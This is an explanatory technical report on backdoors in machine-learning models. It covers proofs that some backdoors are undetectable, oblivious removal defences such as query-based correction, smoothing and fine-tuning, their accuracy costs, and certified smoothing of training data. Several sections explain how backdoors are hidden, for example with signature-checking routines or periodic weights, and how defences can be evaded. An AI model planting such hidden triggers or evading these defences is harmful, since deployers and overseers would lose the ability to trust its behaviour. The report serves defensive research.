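# What it costs to remove backdoors from AI models without detecting them, and whether the cost is bearable at frontier scale

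## Backdoors that cannot be detected, and defences that do not need to detect them

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a word, phrase, pattern or condition chosen by the attacker. On all other inputs, the model works as its user expects. Backdoors are a risk wherever one party trains a model and another uses it, because the user can measure the model's average accuracy but not what it does on the few inputs that contain the trigger.

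*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the American tax authority, the IRS. The IRS wants a model that screens tax filings for fraud but lacks the expertise to build one, so it buys one from a company named Eve. Human auditors examine only the filings that the model flags. Eve's model classifies 90% of randomly drawn filings correctly, and the IRS can confirm that figure on its own filings. It cannot so easily find out that Eve has added a secret whitelist, which makes the model pass every filing from certain favoured people. Or Eve may have added a secret perturbation, so that every filing has some tiny change that makes the model pass it, such as "133 E 64th St." for "133 East 64th Street". Only Eve has the key to work out the change, and she can sell it to tax evaders.

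The whitelist is triggered by the taxpayer's identity, so nobody has to alter the filing, while the perturbation is triggered by a detail of spelling. The paper's definition of a backdoor covers both. Very many functions reach 90% accuracy on tax filings, and a backdoor is any procedure that picks one of them to suit the attacker.

Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works and how well a defence works against it. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model still does what the attacker wanted. Clean performance is the accuracy or benchmark score on inputs that contain no trigger. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, write the two conditions for a successful backdoor in an image classifier f, with trigger Δ and target class t, roughly as follows:

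- Pr[f(x + Δ) = t] ≥ 1 − ε_atk, over images x whose true class is not t;
- Pr[f(x) ≠ y] ≤ ε + c, over ordinary images x with true class y.

Here ε_atk is the attacker's small failure rate, ε bounds the error of an ordinary well-trained model, and c is a loss of accuracy too small for the buyer to notice. A defender wants to break the first condition without making the error in the second much worse. Neither the attack success rate nor the error tells us much alone. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) points out that a defence can pass any test of attack success by destroying the model. Measuring the attack success rate also requires inputs that contain the trigger, which researchers have when they planted the backdoor themselves. A defender with a suspect model usually has no such inputs, and has to rely on how the same defence performed against backdoors planted for experiments.

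### What the 2022 theorem proves

An expert hired by the IRS to inspect Eve's model may be unable to detect a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoored models are computationally indistinguishable from honest ones. This means that for any test that runs in a feasible time (polynomial in the size of the problem), the difference between how often it flags backdoored models and how often it flags honest ones shrinks towards zero as the problem grows. Like nearly all proofs in cryptography, these assume that certain mathematical problems are hard.

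The weakest assumption is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* notes that all cryptographic protocols depend on them. Under this assumption, an attacker can backdoor any classifier by adding a routine that reads one part of the input as a digital signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the routine overrides the classifier's output, and otherwise it does nothing. With the secret key, the attacker can sign any input by changing a few unimportant digits, while a valid signature practically never occurs by chance. Somebody with only black-box access, who can submit inputs and read outputs, will never find an input on which the backdoored and original models differ. Somebody who opens the file may well see the signature-checking routine, but they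 still cannot forge a signature.

White-box undetectability is a much stronger property, since it holds against an inspector who has every weight and all the training data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved it for two kinds of network, both with a single hidden layer. In a random Fourier feature network, the training program draws the hidden layer's weights from a Gaussian distribution and trains only the output layer. The attacker instead draws the hidden weights from a distribution that looks Gaussian but has a periodic pattern along one secret direction. Adding a secret vector to the input then shifts every hidden cosine unit by half a period, which flips the sign of each unit and so flips the classification. Detecting the pattern is as hard as certain lattice problems that post-quantum encryption relies on. The other construction uses networks of ReLU units (which output zero for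 negative inputs). It assumes that it is hard to solve sparse PCA, the problem of finding a few coordinates with slightly raised variance in noisy data. In both constructions, the attacker can run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers it uses.

These results are narrow, and the restriction to one hidden layer matters because training a modern deep network adjusts all the weights and might erase a pattern in the initial ones. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) observe a second weakness. An outsider without the key to the Fourier-feature construction can efficiently find adversarial inputs at least as strong as those the backdoor supplies, so the key gives less power than it seems to.

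Later work has extended the theorem, with limitations. Bogdanov and colleagues cover a class of deep feedforward networks, and their backdoors stay hidden even from an inspector with unlimited computing power, up to a small statistical error. But the first layer must be a frozen random compression of the input, and the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. Their backdoor also has a different function, which is to find distant inputs that the network maps to nearly the same output. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, extend the result to language models using program obfuscation, a technique for making code unintelligible that Bogdanov and colleagues judge far from practical. Their construction requires even the honest models to contain obfuscated circuits. Choudhary and colleagues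 prove undetectability for ordinary pre-trained image classifiers, relative to a slightly noised copy of the clean model. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, only conjecture undetectability, but report that none of the defences they tried removed their backdoor without making the classifier unusable.

None of these proofs applies to a large language model trained in the usual way. Theory has not ruled out an undetectable backdoor in such a model, but no one has demonstrated one either.

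How secret a backdoor can be kept also depends on what the attacker controls. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can act only through the labels of poisoned training examples cannot keep the rule that recognises triggers cryptographically secret. If a training procedure can install the rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same procedure. In experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could reconstruct every rule that the attacker could install. This helps a buyer who trusts the trainer and distrusts the data, but it does not help the IRS against Eve, because she controls the weights and the random numbers. The result also does not provide detection or removal, which Kaneko expressly sets aside, and it requires the defender to already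 have examples of triggered inputs.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If no feasible test separates backdoored models from honest ones, passing a test is little evidence that a model has no backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to accept that risk. A customer could avoid it by making the trainer prove that it ran the right computation, but the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training. This approach suits a customer who rents computing power better than one who, like the IRS, is buying expertise.

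The alternative is an oblivious defence, which the defender applies without first finding out whether, or where, the model has a backdoor. A co-author of the 2022 theorem, Or Zamir, compares it to cleaning one's hands, which works even if one doesn't know whether they are dirty. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues formalise the idea by requiring that the result of the defence be essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor. Oblivious defences fall into three families.

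**Provable correction by querying the model.** Vafa (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, explains the principle with a calculator that has occasional bugs. To compute 595 + 1431 safely, the defender draws a random number r and has the calculator work out 595 + r and 1431 − r, then add the two results. The defender repeats this with fresh values of r and keeps the most common answer. If the calculator errs on a random 15% of inputs, something goes wrong in at most about 45% of attempts, since each takes three operations, so the right answer comes up most often. The defence works because whoever planted the bugs cannot predict which sums the calculator will face. It also requires that the answers to random questions determine the answer to the original one, a property that addition has but most tasks are not known to have. The chance of a wrong final answer falls roughly exponentially with the number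 of queries, which the defender chooses.

**Smoothing with noise.** The defender adds random noise to the input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and takes the majority label. The smoothed model returns the label y for which Pr[M(x + e) = y] is largest, where M is the original model, x is the input and e is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, which the defender chooses. A trigger that shifts the input by much less than σ loses its effect, but if σ is very large, the noise hides the input itself. Other versions add the noise to the training data or the weights. Smoothing makes weaker assumptions about the task than correction by queries does, but an attacker who knows σ can design a trigger that changes the input by more. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues add that she can corrupt the model's answers on a whole neighbourhood of inputs, so that averaging over the neighbourhood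 returns the corrupted answer. Eve's whitelist could survive this way if the model passed everything resembling a favoured person's filing as well as the filing itself.

**Further training.** The defender trains the finished model a little longer on data known to be clean, hoping that the backdoor fades and the useful behaviour stays. The defender sets the fine-tuning budget, which consists of the amount of clean data, the number of training steps and the learning rate. Some variants also prune or mask parts of the network. In another, the defender installs a backdoor of their own, called a defensive backdoor, and then trains the model to unlearn it, hoping that unknown backdoors disappear with it. This family is the easiest to apply to a large model but has the least theory behind it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that any network can be rewritten with one extra layer so that it computes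 the same function but gradient descent never changes it. A defender would presumably notice that the weights were not changing, but the construction rules out any general guarantee that more training removes backdoors. In Choudhary and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning reduced attack success in some configurations but not in others.

### Why clean models pay as well

A defence that begins with detection leaves a clean model untreated unless the detector raises a false alarm, whereas an oblivious defence treats every model. If one model in a thousand has a backdoor, the owners of the other 999 still bear the full cost of the treatment, and none of them can know that they did not need it.

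Xu and colleagues measured how much accuracy small image classifiers lose to such defences. They ran eight defences on poisoned models and on a clean twin, a model trained by the same recipe with almost none of the poison. Seven of the eight lowered the twin's accuracy, by between 0.13 percentage points for plain fine-tuning and 5.70 for a method called I-BAU, though one of the seven did so only when its detector gave a false alarm. The eighth wrecked the twin. The researchers also forced a defence that normally repairs a model only after detecting a backdoor to repair one that had never had a backdoor. Accuracy fell by 3.40 points, a very direct measure of what changes when a defender gives up on detection.

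The loss of accuracy depends as much on the settings as on the method. Fine-pruning, which removes little-used units and then retrains, lowered the accuracy of a model without a backdoor by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points with all of it. A defender with all the clean data could also consider training a new model instead. Defences can also require more computation. In the buggy calculator example, a vote over 21 attempts takes 63 operations instead of one.

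Losses of this size on small photographs are weak evidence of how much a frontier-scale model would lose. A frontier-scale model is a general-purpose model among the largest of its time, which in late 2026 means one trained with roughly 10^26 floating-point operations or more. The developer of such a model would have to accept the loss on every copy and every task to guard against a backdoor that may not exist. Whether that is reasonable depends on how many triggers the defence removes, including those nobody knew to test for, on how much it reduces clean performance, and on whether that loss grows or shrinks as models get larger.

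## Check what the provable methods guarantee and how much accuracy they lose

Correction by querying comes with a proof that no backdoor survives, however well hidden. The proof holds only for certain kinds of data and only if the suspect model is already very accurate. Before relying on the proof, a defender has to check both conditions and compare the method's cost with the cost of training a new model.

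The technique goes back to work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues analyse a simple case, a version of the buggy calculator that works modulo n, so results wrap round at n like the hours on a clock. Each attempt at x + y computes (x + u) + (y − u) for a new random u. If the errors are scattered at random, a majority vote over s attempts lowers the chance of a wrong answer from 15% to e^−Ω(s) + e^−Ω(n). The first term shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The second covers the unlikely case that the errors happen to cluster on sums involving x or y.

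This scheme would not stop an attacker who chooses where the errors go. The number x appears in the first addition of every attempt, so Eve could make every attempt fail by corrupting all the sums that begin with x, roughly one addition in n. To protect against such an attacker, the defender must ask questions that each, taken alone, look like a random draw from the ordinary data. A task is randomly self-reducible if one can work out the answer on any input from the answers on such random inputs.

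Polynomials over a finite field (a number system with finitely many elements, in which division works) have this property. Vafa describes how a defender can find the value of a degree-d polynomial at a point x*. The defender picks a random direction b and queries the model at x* + b, x* + 2b and so on up to x* + (d + 1)b. Each of these points is uniformly random on its own, so if the model is wrong on at most 1/(3(d + 1)) of inputs, all d + 1 answers are correct with probability at least 2/3. Along the line, the polynomial has a single variable, so d + 1 values determine it and the defender can calculate its value at x*. Repeating this with new directions makes a wrong result very unlikely. The procedure loses no accuracy, because answers in a finite field are either exactly right or wrong. With real numbers, the model's answers are only approximately right, and the errors grow in the calculation.

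### What "secure" means here

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define a mitigator as an algorithm that can query the suspect model f and draw clean labelled samples from the data distribution D. It is a secure ε₀ → ε₁ mitigator for a family of data distributions if, for every D in the family, there is a distribution of clean models G_ideal such that the following holds for every f with loss at most ε₀:

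- the distribution of the mitigator's output differs from G_ideal by at most μ(s);
- the output has loss at most ε₁, except with probability μ(s).

Here s is a security parameter, which the defender can raise by making more queries, and μ(s) shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in s. G_ideal depends on D but not on f, so Eve's choice among all the sufficiently accurate functions makes almost no difference to what the defender ends up with. G_ideal could be the distribution of models that honest training would have produced. The definition doesn't depend on how a backdoor works, so it covers backdoors that nobody has thought of yet. The reasoning is similar to that of differential privacy, where an analysis gives almost the same result whether or not it includes one person's data.

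Under this definition, Eve cannot choose which tax filings the mitigated model misjudges. The model may still misjudge any particular filing, since even a clean model makes mistakes.

The strength of the guarantee depends on how one measures the difference between the output and G_ideal. The strictest measure is total variation distance, under which even an observer with unlimited computing power could hardly tell the two apart. A weaker one, cutoff loss, applies to models that predict numbers. It requires only that the prediction on every input lie within δ of the clean model's prediction, except with negligible probability. In the basic linear method below, the attacker, Eve, fully controls where the prediction falls within that margin. If a threshold turns the number into a decision, she can push a borderline case to either side. The defender can limit her influence by adding a random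 offset and rounding down to a multiple of βδ. She then changes the result with probability at most about 1/β, but the permitted error grows to (1 + β)δ. With β = 10, she has at most about a 10% chance of changing the result, and the error bound is 11 times as large.

The defender can check whether f is accurate enough by testing it on O(1/ε₀²) clean samples. It is harder to test whether D belongs to the right family, and in general the defender has to assume that it does. This is the scheme's only security assumption, and it concerns the process that generates the data, which Eve is supposed not to control.

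A global mitigator produces a clean model, which the defender can use on any number of inputs. A local mitigator returns a clean prediction for one input x*, so the defender has to run it again for each new input. In the theorems below, n is the number of input features.

| True labels are close to | Suspect model must have | Output has | Clean samples | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a τ-heavy function (global) | squared loss O(τ²) | squared loss O(τ²) | O((s + log(1/τ))/(τ²(ε₁ − ε₀))), once | polynomial in n, 1/τ and s, once |
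| a linear function, basic method (local) | error at most δ/20n on 99% of inputs | error at most δ | none | O(s) per prediction |
| a linear function with benign noise (local) | error at most δ/n on 90% of inputs | error at most δ/n^(1/10), for large n | s per prediction | 2s per prediction |
| a polynomial of degree d (local) | error at most δ/O(nd²)^d on all but 1/(20d) of inputs | error at most δ | none | s(d + 1) per prediction |

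### Fourier-heavy functions: little loss, but a strict entry requirement

The global method applies to functions of n yes/no features, coded as +1 and −1, when all combinations of features are equally likely. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity is the product of some subset of the features. The function is τ-heavy if every weight is zero or at least τ in absolute value. Examples include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few features.

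If the suspect model f and the best τ-heavy function h both have squared loss of at most (τ/6)², no weight in f differs from the corresponding weight in h by more than τ/3. Parities that h uses therefore have weights of at least 2τ/3 in f, and the other parities have weights of at most τ/3. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm, a query method from cryptography, finds the parities with large weights, which are the ones h uses. Eve cannot change this list without making f too inaccurate to pass the initial check. The defender keeps only the list from Eve's model, discards its weights and estimates new ones from clean samples.

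This method achieves total variation security and loses almost no accuracy. Given enough clean samples, the output model's squared loss can be arbitrarily close to ε₀, the limit on the input model's loss. With yes/no labels, the proven upper bound on the error rate is a little over four times ε₀.

The entry requirement is hard to meet. For yes/no labels, the suspect model may err on at most (τ/12)² of inputs. Even at τ = 1, the largest possible value, that is 0.7%, so Eve's fraud model, with its 10% error rate, would not qualify. A decision tree of depth 10 over 1,000 features has τ of about 0.002, so the permitted error rate is about 3 in 100 million. To confirm this rate with 95% confidence, a defender would need to test the model on roughly 100 million labelled examples and find no mistakes. The technique does not allow a much looser limit. If the permitted squared loss were τ², Eve could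 delete one parity from the model, and the defender's list would lack it too.

In return, the method can take far less computation than learning. The standard algorithm for learning functions of degree log n from random examples takes on the order of n^(log n) steps, or about 10^30 for n = 1,000. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm exists even for functions that depend on only log n features. The mitigator runs in polynomial time because it can query a model that has already learned the function.

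### Linear functions: why the error grows with the number of features

The local methods assume that inputs are uniformly distributed over a bounded convex region, such as a ball, and that labels are close to a linear function, possibly with a constant term. Splitting x* into u and x* − u, as with addition, fails here because x* − u depends on x*, which the attacker may have chosen. The point x* − u may also lie outside the region where the model was tested.

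Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues replace splitting with correlated sampling. The defender draws a point x uniformly from the region and extends the line from x* through x to the boundary, at distance t from x*. The defender then picks a second point x′ on this line, at a distance r from x* drawn with density (n/tⁿ)rⁿ⁻¹. Each point on its own is uniformly distributed, so the model is probably accurate on both. The defender extrapolates linearly from the model's two answers to get the value at x*.

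Drawing x′ uniformly along the line would be a mistake. If x* is the centre of a ball, half of the draws would land within half a radius of it, but in n dimensions that inner ball holds only 2⁻ⁿ of the volume. Eve could corrupt the model throughout the inner ball without measurably changing its accuracy, and half of the defender's samples would come from the corrupted region.

The correct density places almost every point close to the boundary. With n = 1,000, the middle half of all draws lie between 99.86% and 99.97% of the way from x* to the boundary. So the defender knows the function at two points that are typically about a thousandth of the line's length apart. Extrapolating from them over the whole length multiplies any error in the two answers by a factor of order n.

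The algorithm discards pairs of points too close together, which leaves at least one pair in eight on average. For the remaining pairs, the error in the extrapolated value is at most 9n times the larger error at the two points. The defender takes the median over many pairs, so occasional corrupted answers have no effect. For n = 1,000 and a target error of 0.1, the theorem requires a model accurate to 0.1/20,000 = 0.000005 on at least 99% of inputs. On the other 1%, where a backdoor could be, the model may be wrong by any amount. The labels must also lie within 0.000005 of some linear function on 99% of inputs, a condition few measured quantities would meet.

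The number of queries does not grow with n, but it is large. The proof uses 320s pairs, so s = 10 means up to 6,400 queries for each prediction, with a failure probability of at most 0.02%. A practical version could probably use fewer queries than the proof does. Still, a defender can learn a linear function of 1,000 features from scratch with only on the order of 1,000 labelled examples, and needs to do it only once. Anyone with a few thousand clean labels would do better to fit their own regression and discard Eve's model.

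### The improved linear method and its hidden constant

A second method reduces the growth in error under the further assumption that label noise is benign, meaning that each label is a linear function of the input plus random noise that is independent of the input, symmetric about zero and very small (of order δ/n). The proof shows that an attacker can then shift the prediction only through systematic errors in f that are correlated with distance from x*. The defender measures these errors by comparing f with clean labels and subtracts their effect, which leaves errors that are symmetric about the true value. The defender then divides the estimates into batches, takes the median of each and averages the medians.

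The result is unbiased, so Eve cannot push the prediction on a chosen input up or down on average, although she can affect how widely it varies. With s = ln(n)√n clean samples, a model accurate to δ/n gives predictions accurate to δ/n^(1/10) if n is large enough.

With the recommended s, "large enough" means n above roughly 10^51, because only then does the theorem's error bound, δ(1/n + ln(s)/s^(1/4)), fall to δ/n^(1/10). For n = 1,000, the recommended s is about 218 and the bound is 1.4δ, whereas δ/n^(1/10) would be 0.5δ. The proof's bound on the probability of a larger error is also above 1 at this size, so it rules nothing out. The theorem shows that growth slower than n is possible in principle, but a defender cannot use its figures for a model with thousands or even billions of features.

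### Polynomials: a factor that compounds with the degree

For a polynomial of degree d, the defender draws d + 1 points on a line through x*, each uniformly distributed on its own, fits a one-variable polynomial to the model's answers, and extrapolates to x*. Extrapolation magnifies errors by up to about (nd²)^d, ignoring constants. To keep the final error within δ, the model must be accurate to δ/(4(80nd²)^d). With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, degree 2 requires accuracy of about 2 × 10⁻¹³. Degree 3 requires about 7 × 10⁻²⁰, which is finer than the relative precision of ordinary 64-bit arithmetic.

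Mitigation saves more compared with learning here than it does for linear functions. Learning a degree-2 polynomial in 1,000 variables means learning about 500,000 coefficients. The mitigator uses no labels, and about 5,500 queries per prediction reduce the proof's failure probability to 0.01%. A defender who somehow had such an accurate model but few labels would benefit greatly.

Better algebra could reduce the factor but not eliminate it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare the zero polynomial with (1 − |x|²)^(d/2) on the unit ball. The second polynomial equals 1 at the centre, but in high dimensions nearly all the volume lies near the surface, where it is close to zero. The two differ by less than n^(−d/4) on all but a fraction e^(−√n/2) of the ball. If Eve supplies a model that always returns zero, it is accurate for either polynomial, and a defender who can only query it cannot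 tell whether the value at the centre should be 0 or 1. Anyone who wants to recover the true function must therefore accept an error factor of n^Ω(d). Recovering the true function is a somewhat stricter goal than the definition of security, which requires agreement only with a clean model of the defender's choosing.

### When mitigation cannot be cheaper than retraining

A defender with enough clean data can always train a new model, so a mitigator is useful only if it uses far fewer resources. Vafa's definition of a secure mitigation algorithm requires it to be significantly more efficient than learning again from fresh samples.

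Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman to show that no black-box method can meet this requirement for all data distributions. If some mitigator worked for every distribution, a learner could draw a moderately large clean sample, treat it as the entire distribution, and run the mitigator on it. Whenever the mitigator queried the suspect model, the learner could look up the answer in the sample. The learner would then obtain an accurate model without Eve's, with about the same resources. A better proof therefore cannot remove the assumption about the data, at least while the defender can only query the model.

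The argument fails when the mitigator only has to work for a specific distribution, such as uniform inputs, because a finite sample looks nothing like a uniform distribution over the whole space. But knowing the input distribution is not enough either. If the labels have no structure, for example because each is set by a separate coin toss, the answer on one input gives no information about any other, so a mitigator can do no better than keep a table of the answers it has seen. The paper shows that any mitigator using k samples and q queries gives no advantage over a learner using O(k + q) samples.

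Mitigation has an advantage between these extremes, where queries reveal structure that is hard to find from random examples. The standard example is a noisy parity function. Cryptographers widely believe that no efficient algorithm can learn one from random examples, but the Goldreich–Levin algorithm does so efficiently by querying chosen inputs.

### How rare the triggered inputs must be

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models the problem differently, as a game for yes/no classifiers, and shows how the size of the model class limits a defender. The attacker chooses a data distribution and an original function f from some class. A trigger x* is then drawn at random from the distribution. The attacker replaces f with a function f* from the same class that gives a different answer on x* but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of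 inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to determine which.

The defence checks each input as it arrives, without first having to judge whether the model is backdoored. Since answers are yes or no, a defender who recognises a trigger can correct the answer by reversing it. Unlike in the work on oblivious defence, the defender can inspect the model's code but has no clean labels, and the attacker chooses the data distribution but not the trigger. Eve's whitelist falls outside this setting because she picks the favoured people herself. Christiano and colleagues need the restriction on choosing triggers because an attacker who saw the trigger before choosing f could make the honest and backdoored cases look identical.

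Their main result depends on the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs the class can label in every possible way. With unlimited computing time, the best achievable probability of winning is 1 − Θ(VC × ε), or 1/2 if that is larger, where ε is the triggered share of inputs. This probability approaches 1 only if ε is o(1/VC), meaning that ε becomes negligible compared with 1/VC.

The condition comes from two competing requirements on sample size. The defender draws a sample of inputs, labels them with the suspect function, learns a new function from them and checks whether it agrees with the suspect function on the input in question. The sample must be small enough that it probably contains no corrupted inputs, which limits it to about 1/(5ε) examples. It must also be much larger than the VC dimension, or the new function will be unreliable. Repeating the procedure and taking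 a majority vote helps when some samples contain corrupted inputs, but it cannot make up for samples that are too small.

In the proof, the chance of an error is at most about 15 × VC × ε. To be right 99% of the time, the defender needs the triggered share, ε, to be below 1/(1,500 × VC). For linear classifiers with 1,000 features, whose VC dimension is 1,001, this is about one input in 1.5 million. For a class with a VC dimension of a billion, it is one in 1.5 trillion, so a trigger word that occurred naturally in one document in a million would be far too common. The VC dimension of neural networks generally grows with the number of weights, so the guarantee is limited to rarer triggers as models get larger. This limit is for the worst-case data distribution, and it is tight when the attacker can concentrate the data on inputs that the class can label arbitrarily. Real data may allow more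 common triggers.

An attacker can easily make triggers rarer than this, for example by requiring a digital signature. Such a backdoor satisfies the statistical condition, but the defence above takes exponential time to run against it. Christiano and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, assuming that one-way functions and a strong form of program obfuscation exist. The attacker starts with an obfuscated function whose outputs look random, changes its output only on the trigger, and obfuscates it again. Even given the code and the trigger, an efficient defender can do only negligibly better than guessing at detecting the backdoor.

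If a model is simple enough, a defender with access to its code can defend it with very little computation. When a decision tree has polynomially many leaves and inputs are uniform, the defender only has to check the depth of the leaf that the input reaches. A backdoor that affects very few inputs has to involve a very deep leaf, which ordinary inputs seldom reach. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a defender who rejected every input that reached a depth of 20 or more would reject fewer than one random input in 1,000. The check takes one evaluation of the tree and no samples, which is less than any learning algorithm needs.

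### What is missing for language

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues do not show that any of their proofs' assumptions about data hold for natural language. The proofs require inputs drawn uniformly from a simple mathematical space, but nobody can write down the distribution that prompts come from. They also require correct answers to lie close to a linear, low-degree or Fourier-heavy function of the input. The local methods also require the answer to be a single number, with a meaningful distance between a good prediction and a bad one. A request to write a program or summarise a contract has many acceptable answers and no obvious way to measure such a distance.

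The most basic gap is that natural language may not be random self-reducible. In lecture notes from April 2026, Vafa still listed as an open question whether it has this property "in any meaningful way". To use the property, a defender would need to turn any prompt into several others, each indistinguishable from ordinary traffic on its own, whose correct answers together determine the answer to the original. Paraphrasing the prompt does not work, because paraphrases keep its meaning and Eve could have planted the same behaviour for all of them. She can defeat smoothing in the same way. Breaking a question into general sub-questions comes closer, but someone would have to show that the sub-questions do not reveal the original and that their answers are enough to reconstruct its answer.

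## Choose the noise level and the certified radius when smoothing the training data

A defender who trains the model and distrusts only the data can prove that a small change to the data did not alter a prediction, without assuming anything about the structure of the task. Suppose the IRS trains its own fraud model on filings collected by outside contractors, some of whom may have taken bribes. It could train many models, each on a copy of the filings with different random noise added, and take a majority vote. If the majority is large enough, a small change to the filings cannot have altered the result. Each prediction then has a certified radius, which is the largest change an attacker could make to the filings with the prediction guaranteed to stay the same.

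As when smoothing inputs, the defender chooses the noise level σ. If σ is too small, the certified radius is smaller than any trigger an attacker is likely to use, and if σ is too large, the models cannot learn the task.

### How a vote becomes a certificate

The standard procedure comes from Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, and applies to classifiers whose inputs are lists of numbers, such as images:

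1. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of every training image. Leave the labels alone.
2. Train a model on the noised images. Repeat with fresh noise until there are N models.
3. Give the test image to all N models and count the votes for each label.
4. Compute the certified radius R from the vote shares. If R is smaller than the attack the defender wants to withstand, abstain.

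The defence is oblivious because the certified radius R depends only on the votes of models trained on the available data, whether or not anyone has poisoned that data.

In step 3, the test image needs noise too, because models trained on noisy images do badly on clean ones. Drawing new noise each time would weaken the bound, so RAB hashes each trained model's file and uses the hash as the random seed, which fixes the noise for that model. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the vote classifies correctly with at least the stated radius. On ImageNette, a ten-class set of photographs, Weber and colleagues measured certified accuracy at small radii of about 20% without this seeded noise and about 80% with it.

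RAB guarantees that a triggered image gets the same label it would have gotten if the trigger had never been in the training images. This leaves several gaps. RAB adds no noise to labels, so the trigger-free training set used for comparison still contains any wrong labels the attacker introduced. The test image keeps its trigger, which might mislead even a clean model. In the paper's experiments, all the models that vote on the label start from the same pre-trained weights, so a backdoor in those weights would be in every model and the certificate would not cover it.

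### The radius formula

Let δᵢ be the attacker's change to training image i, and let ‖δᵢ‖ be its length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The size of the whole attack is s = √(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + …). Let p_A be a lower bound on the leading label's share of the vote and p_B an upper bound on the runner-up's share. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28.

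A noised training set can be pictured as a point in a space that has one dimension for each pixel of each image. The possible noised sets form a round cloud, and taking out the trigger moves the cloud by a distance s. The leader loses most if the sets that vote for it all lie on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the move. In that case its share falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ). The runner-up's share rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + s/σ). The leader still wins if

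Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ > Φ⁻¹(p_B) + s/σ,

which means that s must be less than

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The flat boundary is the worst case because of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem about the best possible statistical test between two hypotheses. Weber and colleagues also prove that the vote shares alone cannot justify a larger radius. A better certificate therefore needs either more information about the models or a different kind of randomness.

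The radius R limits the total perturbation s across all the poisoned images. If r images carry the same trigger δ, then s = √r ‖δ‖, and the certificate holds only if ‖δ‖ < R/√r. If an attacker poisons 100 images instead of one, the limit on ‖δ‖ falls to a tenth of its value.

With σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. That covers one image with a trigger of length 0.64, or 100 images with triggers of length 0.064. Reaching R = 2 at the same noise level requires a leading share of about 0.99997, assuming the runner-up has the rest. At σ = 1, a leading share of 0.977 is enough. Doubling σ doubles the radius for given vote shares, but it makes the models less accurate and less likely to agree, so the leading share falls.

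### Why certified accuracy suddenly drops to zero

The defender has to estimate the true vote shares from N models. Even if all N agree, the true share p_A could be a little below 1. RAB allows an error probability of 0.1%, so unanimous agreement establishes only that p_A is at least 0.001^(1/N). For 1,000 models this bound is 0.9931, which limits the certified radius to 2.46σ, however easy the input is.

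The limits for some common settings are as follows.

| Models trained | Largest R at σ = 0.2 | Largest R at σ = 0.5 | Largest R at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 1.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.64 | 1.60 | 3.20 |

Many easy inputs reach the limit together, so a plot of certified accuracy against radius slopes down gently and then drops to zero. Weber and colleagues saw such drops in their experiments.

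Training ten times as many models raises the limit on the certified radius by only about 30%. To certify R = 2, a defender would need about 218,000 models at σ = 0.5 but only about 300 at σ = 1, with all the models in agreement in both cases. A defender who needs a larger radius should therefore try adding more noise before training more models. Training even a few extra copies of a very large model may be unaffordable.

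K-nearest-neighbour classifiers avoid the limit. They label an input by a vote among the K most similar training examples, and Weber and colleagues found a way to calculate their exact vote shares under Gaussian noise without training any models. With K = 3, this took about 2.5 seconds per input. The method worked quite well on a table of e-mail features for spam filtering, where clean accuracy fell only from 98.7% to 98.4%. On small images, the classifier is too simple to be useful. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, its clean accuracy fell from 83.2% to 77.3% and its certified accuracy was at most 1.6%.

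### What the first experiments achieved

The first attempts at such certificates covered little. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, used only the digits 1 and 7 from MNIST and made every pixel black or white. They trained 10,000 two-layer networks on 100 images. Instead of adding Gaussian noise, they flipped each training label, and each pixel in the training and test images, with probability 0.1. The certified radius is therefore a number of changes rather than a Euclidean length. The certificate guaranteed a correct answer on 36% of 1,000 test images when the attacker changed at most two pixels or labels in total.

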